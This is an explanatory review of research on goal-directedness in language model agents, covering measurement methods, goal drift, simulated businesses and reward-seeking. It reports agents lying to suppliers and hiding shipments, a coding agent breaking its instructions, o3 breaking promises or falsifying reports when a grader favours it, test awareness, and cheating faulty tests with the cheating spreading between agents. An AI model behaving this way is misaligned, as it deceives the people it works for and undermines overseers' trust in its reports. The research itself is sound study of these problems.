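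MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They compare an agent's choices with those of an imaginary goal-seeker that picks option d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

where U scores how well an option serves the goal, and the sum covers all the options. The constant β sets how reliably the goal-seeker picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it always chooses the best. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better this goal-seeker predicts the agent than chance does, using whichever β predicts best:

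MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of options, the sum covers the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the agent's actual behavior. When one decision affects the next, a value that also accounts for later steps replaces U.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and can go either way. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which makes the goal-seeker choose the cheese with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The goal-seeker's average log probability for the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

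| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The last row gets a high score because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is just as unlikely to be acting by accident. The score stays the same if U doubles, and it is zero for any goal that the agent's actions can't affect. Perfect behaviour scores lower when the goal is easier, because success is then weaker evidence that the agent was trying. MacDermott and colleagues found this in a simulated grid beside a cliff when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four.

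A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off would also get a MEG score of 0.69 per decision. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behavior than chance does. It doesn't compare the goal with other explanations, such as the thermostat's wiring, so a high score doesn't show that we need a goal to explain the behavior.

The result also depends on which effects a researcher measures. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. An agent could also get a misleadingly low score if it pursued something that nobody measured.

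MEG also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. If an agent can affect next week's profits only through tomorrow's stock, its MEG score for tomorrow's stock must be at least as high as its score for next week's profits. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might reveal the agent's real goal, as in the causal account.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by looking inside a model. The answers do depend on a researcher's choices, but they aren't arbitrary, because once the researcher has decided to ask about cheese, the mouse's behaviour determines the score.

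### Whether an agent uses the abilities it has

The mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time could be keen but have a poor sense of smell, or it could have an excellent nose and not much interest in cheese. Everitt and colleagues try to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (R(actual) − R(random)) / (R(full use) − R(random))

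R(actual) is how well the agent does, R(random) is how well it would do by acting at random, and R(full use) is how well it would do if it fully used its abilities. An agent with limited abilities can therefore score 1 on a task it doesn't solve perfectly.

To estimate R(full use), the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always estimated heights as accurately as it had in that test.

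Suppose there are five blocks. Two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. A model's accuracy on single blocks would let it reach 17.0, but its towers average only 16.2. Its score is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain its accuracy would allow, which is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but both seemed to fall a little short on tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking them.

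The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks and in a test of persistence, in which a tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. The researchers also used the system prompt to tell one model either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. The encouragement helped, but the model still performed well below its abilities.

A model may score low because it is also serving another goal, rather than because it lacks direction. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could discourage a model from taking a tenth measurement. People make similar compromises to save energy. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones, though the drop in measurements supports this. Reasoning models often invented the environment's replies, so Everitt and colleagues couldn't include them,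 and the scores of the models they did include are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### Looking inside an agent in a maze

Both measures rely on behaviour, but *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also examined the model's activations. The researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square one step at a time in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with varying numbers of walls. They showed the model the whole grid as text because language models explore hidden grids badly, which would have made it hard to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

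The model always took a best possible step in open grids but did so only 66.6 per cent of the time in the most maze-like ones. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference. These changes would have affected the performance of a model that relied on a habit such as "usually go right", so the goal's location evidently influenced this model's steps.

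The model pursued its assigned goal, but something that looked like a goal could distract it. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken steps were towards the key. In another grid, two paths were equally short but one had a useless key on it, and the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

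Next, they trained small networks called probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began reasoning. The best probe identified up to 75.7 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even in the largest grids, but was worse at finding walls.

These maps helped explain some of the model's mistakes. An agent can be fully goal-directed and still go the wrong way if its map is wrong. On average, 57.9 per cent of the steps that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches would occur by chance, though, because more than one of the four directions is often correct. The model's steps also fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so the probe had evidently missed some of what the model was using. Arghal and colleagues think this is partly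 because they reduced a blurred map to a single position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the steps, but this also makes a chance match more likely.

The representational account also requires the map to guide the agent's steps. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's activations on one grid with its activations on a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place. If the model had relied on the activations they replaced, its choice of step should have changed. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had found the maps, did not change the model's choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its answer.

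Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result reveals little about an internal map. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal link as an open problem. Their study shows that the model contains information about the goal and that this information fits its behaviour fairly well, but not that the maps they reconstructed guide that behaviour.

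### Does a plan steer the agent?

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans that the model had not written down. A probe correctly predicted the model's next step 41.5 per cent of the time from its activations before reasoning and 66.5 per cent of the time from those after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted all of the first five steps 7.3 per cent of the time from the activations before reasoning, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more steps, the probe did better with the activations from before reasoning than with those from after. Reasoning seems to make the model's activations more informative about the next step at the expense of information about the longer plan.

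A written plan is easier to inspect, but the agent might have taken the same actions without it. One way to check is to change the plan while keeping the goal the same. The shop could first swap two steps whose order doesn't matter. If the agent follows the new order, the plan is guiding its actions. The shop could then insert a step that would spoil the result, such as dividing by 100 twice. An agent that carries out this step is following the plan even though it defeats the goal, while one that notices and corrects the error is using the plan as a means to the goal. Both tests are needed because an agent that ignored its plan would pass the second.

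Cloos and colleagues ran a related test on a technique rather than a plan. After they deleted the technique from an island agent's notes, the agent built fewer towers.

Researchers can also change the goal while keeping the record of past work the same. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to maximise profit while running a simulated investment fund for 15 rounds. They then edited the original instructions to make the goal minimising carbon emissions, without adding a message about the change, and had the agents continue for 10 more rounds.

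The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, so their earlier actions apparently influenced them more than the stated goal did. Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it reasoned before acting. The reasoning must therefore have affected its actions, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it mattered. The agents also had no way of knowing that anyone had changed the instructions. They saw an instruction to cut emissions followed by a long record of doing the opposite, and an agent could reasonably conclude that it had misunderstood the instruction.

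### Three ways to depart from a goal

An agent that ends up far from its assigned goal may have lost track of it, pursued it badly or abandoned it for something else. Asking the agent to state its goal, and then reminding it of the goal, would help distinguish these cases. An agent that has lost track of the goal will state it wrongly and should return to it after the reminder. An agent that is pursuing the goal badly will state it correctly and take steps meant to serve it. An agent that has abandoned the goal will competently pursue something else even after the reminder.

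Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed the investment-fund simulation to measure goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal. Each agent received a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. News articles and emails then pushed it towards the other goal without ever telling it to change. The drift score is

drift = share invested according to the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

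with a minimum of 0. If an agent invests 80 per cent of its budget according to its goal when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure, it scores 0.2.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the prompt added that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other. Much of the drift under the simple prompt may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their goal. A fund manager told to maximise profit might reasonably think that the owners' worries about pollution still count.

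The researchers also told agents to pursue profit temporarily, as a step towards reducing emissions, and then to return to the original goal. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. Agents generally failed to sell old stocks more often than they failed to buy the right new ones.

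Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the temporary phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, which suggests that the original instruction's distance in the context was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past actions with nonsense sentences, drift grew with the number of sentences. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

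At the end of each run in the hardest version, the researchers asked the agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini named a goal other than the assigned one in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. The experiment didn't include a reminder of the assigned goal, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o mini had lost track of that goal or adopted a new one.

Most newer models resist this pressure. Menon and colleagues found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any of the more recent models they tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used a score that lets an agent recover after a mistake:

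drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

The models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Given GPT-4o mini's record of the first 30 rounds, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently stuck to the assigned goal.

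In another version, the models inherited the work of an agent that had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 rounds. Most models knew the current goal but pursued it badly, investing new money correctly but keeping the old stocks even though their instructions covered the whole budget. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently eliminated its drift within 10 rounds.

Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated hospital emergency room, where the assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, the same models recovered much better from a bad start. Menon and colleagues suggest that the agents had fewer ways to go wrong because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

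The clearest evidence of agents abandoning one goal for another comes from programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, an agent working on a payment service was told to use a stored login for speed instead of checking it again each time, but the code contained comments in favour of the more secure method. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but violated it in all ten runs by the ninth task. A second model, used to detect only deliberate violations, found the same rise in violations, so GPT-5 mini hadn't just forgotten the rule.

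GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 readily broke instructions that conflicted with privacy or security but mostly followed instructions that protected either. Comments did lead Grok Code Fast 1 to export personal data without anonymizing it, against its instructions. Saebo and colleagues infer that models hold some values more strongly than others and that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security concern. But some of the comments claimed to be legal notices about serious violations, and a careful employee who read one might also break a company rule, believing the employer would want this.

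### A simulated year in business

Running a business takes much longer than these experiments and gives an agent many more chances to make mistakes. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents run a simulated vending machine. In one run of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated its orders as delivered and tried to stock the machine with them. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, emailed executives about a critical failure and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model reported them as unauthorised.

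Sonnet abandoned its goal only after misreading the situation. If the business had in fact failed, closing it might have been sensible. Similarly, the *Pokémon* agent that wrongly recorded having crossed a mountain had the right goal but a false belief.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year. An agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock the vending machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. The agent can keep notes and set reminders, and it is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

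Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September:

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

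According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. These models can evidently stick to an assigned goal through thousands of steps. But the balance also reflects business skill, so differences in balance between models don't measure differences in goal-directedness. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out that language models play the suppliers, which makes the runs hard to repeat exactly. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that researchers have also simulated online shops and a supermarket.

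Some agents pursued the goal dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 understated the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about a fifth when it told another supplier what it had been paying. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying.

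The lies suggest that the agents were choosing actions for their effect on profit. But Opus 5.5 considered price-fixing with its rivals about thirty times and refused every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined such schemes in all six of its games against other agents. A purely profit-seeking agent would refuse only if it expected to lose money or get caught. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require this kind of partial goal-directedness, in which the end doesn't justify every means.

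Claude Fable 5.2 did surprisingly badly, finishing 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognized that it was being tested and recalled the benchmark's paper. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that customer complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Fable 5.2 apparently hadn't lost track of its goal, but it isn't clear whether it was using all its ability. Everitt and colleagues' method could help clarify this by testing whether it bargains better when bargaining is the whole task.

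Results from real businesses are harder still to interpret. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought of and launched five businesses, including one that sells same-day funeral programmes. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000 on 30 November and received no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours.

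| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Astra may have spent little because it sensibly judged that the businesses wouldn't pay off in three days, or because it didn't try very hard to make them work. We can't tell which from the profit figures. A longer trial would help, as would giving the agents better or worse sales figures and checking whether they adjusted their spending accordingly.

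## Whether a goal learned in training is the agent's own

Even if an agent keeps pursuing its goal while running a simulated business for a year, a sceptic can say that the goal belongs to whoever chose the reward. The sceptic argues that because external objectives shaped the model, it has no goals of its own.

People don't usually think that a person's values belong to whoever taught them. Parents may praise a child for telling the truth until the child does so without praise, but nobody concludes that the adult's honesty belongs to the parents. Someone who denies that an agent's trained goals are its own therefore needs a further premise. That premise could be that a system trained on reward ends up wanting only reward, or that an aim can't be a system's own if other people put it there.

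### What the reward selects and what the agent pursues

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through each level instead of going after the coin. The coin determined which behaviour survived training without being the agent's goal.

The mathematics of training shows how this can happen. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update to the weights θ is

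Δθ = η · A · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

where η is the step size, a is the action the model took in situation s, and A is the advantage, which says how much better than expected the reward was. The reward only affects how far the weights move, and in which direction. It isn't part of s, so the model needn't receive it, predict it or have any concept of it.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that those computations may be about anything. *Physics of RL* describes a limiting case in which a model could memorise a table of good actions for every training task.

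Suppose the online shop trains its agent with a reward for every sales total that matches the accountant's. The trained agent might be trying to get the total right, to please the manager or to score well. It might also have no aim and just divide by 100. As long as all four kinds of agent would write the same reports, they would get the same reward.

Training can even spread traits that do nothing to earn the reward. Suppose that 50 of the agent's 100 reports are right, and that 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones include a polite apology. If an update makes right reports 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely, the share with an apology rises from 60 to 64 per cent. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives this change as a covariance:

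change in average trait = Cov(w, s)

Here s is 1 for a report with the trait and 0 for one without, and w is how much more likely the update makes that report. (The full equation adds a term for changes in the trait itself.) *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a simple simulated learner and then to small language models. In the simulation, traits positively correlated with reward became more common, as the equation predicts, and traits negatively correlated with it became less common.

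So knowing the reward an agent was trained on isn't enough to work out its goal. Brown and Young (2026) note that such agents often pursue unintended goals outside training, and that there is no good theory of which ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

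### The analogy with evolution

Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants, but it produced animals that wanted other things. A hungry rat looks for food, and a young monkey takes a puzzle apart because the puzzle interests it. Neither has any idea of genes. Even people who understand the theory don't adopt reproduction as their goal, and many use contraception without feeling that they have failed. Selection for high scores could likewise, in principle, produce a system with aims other than a high score.

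The analogy shows only that this is possible, and it is imperfect. Evolution acts on genes, which build a brain that then learns from its own internal rewards, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts the network directly. A closer comparison might be with what a person learns from rewards during life. That comparison supports Turner's side less, because people sometimes come to seek the reward itself, as with addictive drugs.

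Animals also couldn't have aimed at fitness, because they couldn't represent it. A language model is trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning and automatic graders, and its programming tasks often come with visible tests. The model therefore has the concepts it would need to aim at its own score.

Sceptics may care more that engineers choose rewards for a purpose, while evolution has none. But a purpose behind an urge doesn't seem to make the urge someone else's. Border collies have an urge to herd because shepherds bred them to herd sheep, but the urge is the dogs' own. A collie that has never met a sheep may still try to herd the children in a garden, where herding serves no shepherd's purpose.

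### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Turner's argument shows that reward needn't become the agent's aim, but it doesn't rule out that it will. The main reason to think it might is that aiming at the score works on every task. A trick for adding up orders doesn't help an agent write a web page, but asking what the grader will check may help with both.

*Physics of RL* turns this into a toy model based on the replicator equation, another tool from evolutionary biology. For one task, the basic idea is

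dp/dt = α · p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

where p is the share of attempts in which the model reasons about getting reward, q₁ is the success rate of those attempts, q₀ is the success rate of the others, and α sets how fast the habit changes. If p starts at 0.01, it grows very slowly at first. Meanwhile the model is getting better at the task in the ordinary way, and once q₀ has caught up with q₁, reward-seeking stops spreading.

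With a thousand different tasks, the model may have to learn a thousand ordinary skills, while each success at reward-seeking makes reward-seeking more likely on all the other tasks too. Reward-seeking can then become dominant before the model learns the ordinary skills. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to become dominant. On a log-log plot, the boundary between runs where it did and runs where it didn't was close to a straight line.

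The result depends on assuming that reward-seeking helps on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The post calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help attempts that also involve thinking about reward. One reader objected that arithmetic also helps with many tasks but isn't reward-seeking. That seems right, and it means that varied tasks favour general methods, of which reward-seeking is only one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

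Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since proposed a more general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team wants these measurements to give researchers a common way to compare and test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, and reports checking the framework on several training pipelines. But the framework tracks only how often a trait appears, so researchers would still need other evidence that a given trait is an aim rather than a habit.

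### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two goals by changing the model's beliefs about the grader.

They couldn't just put the new belief in the prompt, because models may treat such a statement as a test. Instead they trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and staff memos. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set and compared the code that the two copies wrote. The score is

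Δ = logit R(grader prefers f) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite)

where R is how often a copy uses feature f, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive score means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to describe a grader whose preferences conflicted with another party's. In early experiments that described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that followed the grader could also have been trying to please users.

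To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The original model already favoured the grader, and the training may not have fully overcome that.

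The researchers then examined four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of the model from each stage, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and both directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tests, copies from later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authorities in general.

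Another experiment tested honesty, because coding style is trivial. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish the task without breaking that promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

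In both columns, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, according to the documents. The late model's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

This is good evidence against a strong reading of Turner's argument, on which models wouldn't take account of reward at all, but it is consistent with Turner's claim that they need not do so. The rise was clear on only two of the four main sets of coding tests, and results on the other two were mixed. On a separate set of tests, the two o3 stages compared were about equally likely to act on what a grader wanted, in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts. The models were also unreleased versions without safety training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open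 model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different to produce the effect.

The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid retraining that would change its other goals. Either would be a problem for the sceptic, because OpenAI's leadership didn't assign o3 the aim of pleasing the grader against the leadership's own interests. The content of such an aim still depends on someone else's judgement, but an employee who cares only about the boss's praise has an ambition that depends on the boss's judgement and is still the employee's own.

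### What would make a goal the agent's own?

If a goal's origin doesn't settle whose it is, something else has to. There are several plausible tests, and each of them has counterexamples.

A goal can be an agent's own even if someone else assigned it. For example, a woman may take over a campaign because her dying mother asked her to, and come to care about it more than her mother did. An agent may also have no real goal even when nobody else assigns it one. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, choose its own rewards. After each answer, the program prompted the model for a score from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and trained it on that score.

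Zhong ran this 60 times with two wordings of the request. Within each wording, the runs differed only in their random seed, yet all 60 models came out somewhat different. One wrote about loving the universe, another produced hyphenated word salad, and another began declaring that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. Nobody assigned the word salad, but it seems to have come from chance and feedback, so it would be strange to call it the model's own goal. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, but it can still serve as a counterexample.

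Persistence without prompting is an imperfect test of whether a goal is an agent's own. A tune stuck in someone's head persists unprompted and isn't a goal, while a father who would do anything to keep his daughter safe may not think about it all afternoon, until she runs towards a road. The test is also hard to apply to language models, which produce nothing until a program calls them. A fairer test would be whether an aim shows up under many prompts that don't mention it. Some stages of o3 pass this test to a degree, since they looked for the grading script in up to a third of attempts on tests aimed at reward-seeking.

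A goal's resistance to change seems to be a poor test of whether it is the agent's own. When Menon and colleagues rewrote an investment agent's instructions, Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the old goal, apparently because it was continuing the pattern of its earlier actions. Frozen weights make every disposition resistant in this sense, including bad habits. People also give up goals that were certainly theirs. Someone who has saved for years to open a restaurant may drop the idea after working in one for a month. It seems more relevant whether the agent would give up the goal for good reasons or only under pressure.

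The philosopher Harry Frankfurt comes closer to explaining that difference by distinguishing wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes the craving didn't move him to take it, so in an important sense the craving isn't his own. On this view, a goal belongs to an agent if the agent endorses it on reflection.

The standard objection is that someone else can instill the endorsement as well as the goal. A person raised to believe in their own inferiority may sincerely endorse a life of serving others. This is easy to do with language models. To build the versions of gpt-oss-120b that pleased a particular party, Højmark and colleagues first instructed the model to act for that party. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove the instruction and present pleasing the party as an intrinsic goal, and trained on the result. A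 model trained this way may describe the goal as its own because the training text described it that way.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, expresses the hope of crafting "a set of values that Claude feels are truly its own". Anthropic also wants to know if Claude comes to disagree after reflection. This would make Claude's endorsement more meaningful, provided training has not already removed the possibility of disagreement. An agent's behaviour would be better evidence of whether a goal is its own than its statements would. Researchers could let an agent edit its own standing instructions over many sessions and see which goals it keeps when neither the prompt nor the score favours them.

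Frankfurt's account also assumes a self that endorses the goal. For an LLM-based agent, this self could be the model, one session of the model, or the model together with a memory file. Some goals may be stored in the model and others in the session or the memory file.

| Where the goal is | What would remove it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Retraining | Late o3 siding with its grader |
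| One session | Starting a new session | A goal in an investment agent's instructions |
| A memory file | Deleting the notes | The island agent's series of 25 different drawings |

The same weights serve many users at once, so two sessions of one model may pursue opposite goals. If the self is the model, neither goal is clearly its own. Each goal could belong to its session if the session is the self, but then the self ends when the session does.

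A short life doesn't seem to prevent an agent from having its own goals. If a person had only an hour to live, what they wanted in that hour would still be theirs. People also don't need an unchanging self to have their own goals, since a religious convert's earlier goals were the convert's own at the time. Stability matters more for long projects, which need something to carry the goal from one day to the next. On the island, the notes did this. But a file isn't an agent, and a different model reading it might ignore the goal, just as the models that took over another agent's investment fund responded differently to the same record. The best candidate for the owner of a long-term goal is therefore the model, the harness and the memory together.

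None of these tests works as a definition. But if an agent pursues a goal in many settings, would give it up for good reasons but not under pressure, and keeps it when free to drop it, there is good reason to consider the goal the agent's own, regardless of who put it there. No experiment has yet applied all three tests to a language model's goals. Sceptics are wrong to infer that a goal isn't the agent's own just because it came from external training, but the goals of present agents may still not be their own.

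### How learning in use could change goals

The goals discussed so far come from training or a prompt. An agent that keeps learning after release could also acquire new goals or revise existing ones while it works. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this might happen.

In the simplest case, work becomes a new phase of training, with rewards that nobody chose with the agent's values in mind. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and salespeople can become more manipulative. The shop's agent might learn from experience that the manager accepts cheerful reports more readily than accurate ones. If the engineers then trained the weights on accepted reports, the update would strengthen whatever in the agent made its reports cheerful.

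Something similar could happen even if no individual agent learns. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that selection continues after release, because customers return to instances that finished earlier jobs and platforms drop those that misbehave. If instances have different notes, the ones whose notes customers like will do more of the work.

Reflection is another route. Suppose an agent is told to be both fast and accurate but faces a task where it can't be both. It might decide that accuracy comes first and save that conclusion, so that every later session starts from it. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, the sequence that includes the post, predicts that such reflection will lead to value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Utilitarians did this when they reduced many moral intuitions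 to the single aim of maximising welfare.

New beliefs could also lead an agent to reflect on its goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity involves no deep fact beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. An agent that changed its mind about what consciousness is might likewise revise its concern for conscious beings.

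One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and the post acknowledges that other researchers disagree with it on this point. It argues that a capable agent still needs the habit of questioning goals, because large tasks involve choosing between subgoals. It is less clear that the habit would extend to the agent's highest goals. If it did, a goal the agent had revised through its own reflection would have a better claim to be its own than the goal it was released with, and its developers would have less control over the agent.

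Goals could also spread between agents that share a memory or weight updates. Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, argues that some goals would spread better than others, because an agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to later instances. Plain-text notes are easier for people to check, but also easier for an agent to copy.

Most of this is argument rather than observation. Developers could also counteract it, for instance by retraining an agent's character a little every day.

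### Agents that learned to cheat from each other

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closest to an experiment on spread between agents. It covers 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the test and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

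Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Vaid also tested whether the cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record, first in the same conversation and then with a fresh agent that had only the first agent's notes.

| Situation | Cheated after an accepted cheat appeared | Cheated without one |
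|---|---|---|
| First problem | 94% | 4% |
| New problem, same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New problem, fresh agent with notes | 39% | 32% |

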